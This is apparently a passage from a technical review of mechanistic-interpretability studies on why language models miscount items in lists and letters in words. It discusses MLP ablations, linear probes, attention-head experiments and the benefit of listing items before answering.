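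Venkatesh tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, but each of the other three gave the same wrong number every time, "8" for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and "14" for Llama 3.2 3B. Linear probes could read the length of the list almost perfectly even at the layers where the wrong answer appeared. Venkatesh concludes that this is a routing failure, in which the model has the count but something keeps it from reaching the answer.

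The probes are weak evidence for this. They rest on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions, and each repetition makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt's length.

The logit lens showed that an MLP about 85 to 93% of the way through each failing model wrote the wrong number. For a list of ten words, this MLP changed the top number in Llama 3.2 1B from 12 to 8, both wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, it changed the top number from 10, which was correct, to 14. But the top number before that MLP was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so the 10 was probably not a count of the list either.

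Venkatesh then disabled the MLP by setting its output either to zero or to its average on lists of ten different words. The table shows the models' answers.

| Words in the list | 1B, normal | 1B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

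Without the MLP, the smaller model got every answer wrong, including the one it had been getting right. The larger model answered correctly once with the MLP's output set to zero. With the averaged output, it was right three times and off by one the other three, which suggests that it has a rough count that the MLP normally overrides.

The failure also depends on how the list looks. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, and Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten repetitions of the digit "1".

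Little of this applies directly to counting letters, because a question about one word contains no list of repeated words to trigger the behavior. But the late MLPs that write a fixed number resemble Qwen's tendency to answer "1". If removing Qwen's last-layer MLP made its letter counts nearly correct, the case for suppression would be much stronger. If Qwen only switched to another fixed answer, as Llama 3.2 1B did for the longest lists, the problem would be earlier in the model.

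### Different models, different mistakes

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models count the items in a bracketed list. Seven instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters received the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items.

The models made different mistakes. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd lengths with nearby even numbers. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B's clustered on a few mid-sized numbers.

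This study has the controls that the letter study lacks. Ait Hou and colleagues scored their probes separately on the prompts each model answered wrongly. The probes gave the true length for 85 to 96% of these prompts, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Always guessing the most common true length among these prompts would have scored 11 to 26%. A longer list still makes a longer prompt, so the probes may partly detect prompt length, as in Venkatesh's experiment.

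They then tested whether models that make the same error need the same fix. For each model, they multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves it. This corrected 20% of the odd-length errors of Qwen2.5-32B and 25% of those of Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% of those of Gemma 2 27B. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

Ait Hou and colleagues distinguish their task, counting items in a list, from counting letters inside a token. Every item in a list is visible to the model, so their percentages are little evidence of how well it counts letters. They found that random strings were easier to count than common words, despite having about four times as many tokens per item. That finding doesn't transfer to letters either, because it concerns the number of tokens in an item, not the letters hidden inside a token.

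Qwen and Gemma both answer "1" to most letter questions, but that doesn't show that the same component is responsible in both. Datta and colleagues' figures suggest that the mechanism differs between models, since attention heads in the last layer contribute 9 points in Qwen and almost nothing in Llama.

### Why listing the items helps

Ait Hou and colleagues also asked three of their models to list the items before giving the number, which raised accuracy to 97% or more. Spelling a word out before editing its letters helps in a similar way. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied why this works by comparing direct answers with answers given after written reasoning, in 12 groups of models. The test material was short records about cities, scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

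When models answered directly, accuracy fell quickly as the number of records grew. In the shortest passages, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

The difference appeared in the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the two models that Shan and colleagues examined most closely. When a model answered directly, certain heads at the final position spread their attention over all the records. When it reasoned first, heads attended mainly to each record just before the model wrote it down.

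The vectors also became easier to tell apart. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier correctly identified a record's place in the sequence for 46% of the records in the passage when the model answered directly, and for 98% of the records that the model had written out in its reasoning.

To test whether the model keeps a running count, Shan and colleagues used reasoning that listed the cities without numbering them. They took the vectors at one listed city and copied them to the city before it in another list. If the vectors hold the model's place in the sequence, the model should skip a record. Qwen skipped one in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when they copied in each model's own vectors. The copied vectors also contain the name of a city, so the model may find its place by the last record it listed as well as by a count.

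The final answer came from the written list. Shan and colleagues found that erasing the vectors at the records in the passage didn't change accuracy, but erasing those at the model's own reasoning lowered it from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma.

The head experiments may also explain why Datta and colleagues found no heads dedicated to letters. Switching off 32 heads at once in Qwen3-8B changed its direct counts by 55% on average, compared with 4% for 32 random heads from the same layers. If letter counting is spread over as many heads, patching them one at a time would show only small effects, much as each of Llama's three rhyming heads could stand in for the others. Checking this would require repeating the group test on letter prompts, because letter counting may use different heads.

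In the part of their study closest to letter counting, Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on Shakespeare, with each character as its own token. The models had to count how often any of three given letters occurred in a shuffled stretch of 256 characters, with answers from 1 to 10. One model answered directly and reached 21% accuracy. The other first wrote out each matching letter, without numbering them, and reached 95%.

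Neither model had to know how a token is spelled, so the 21% reflects trouble with counting alone. These are four-layer models trained on little text, and finding three letters among 256 characters is much harder than finding the r's in one word. Even so, the result fits what Rabe and colleagues found in much larger models, which still miscounted most words when spellings were added to their input but they had to answer immediately.
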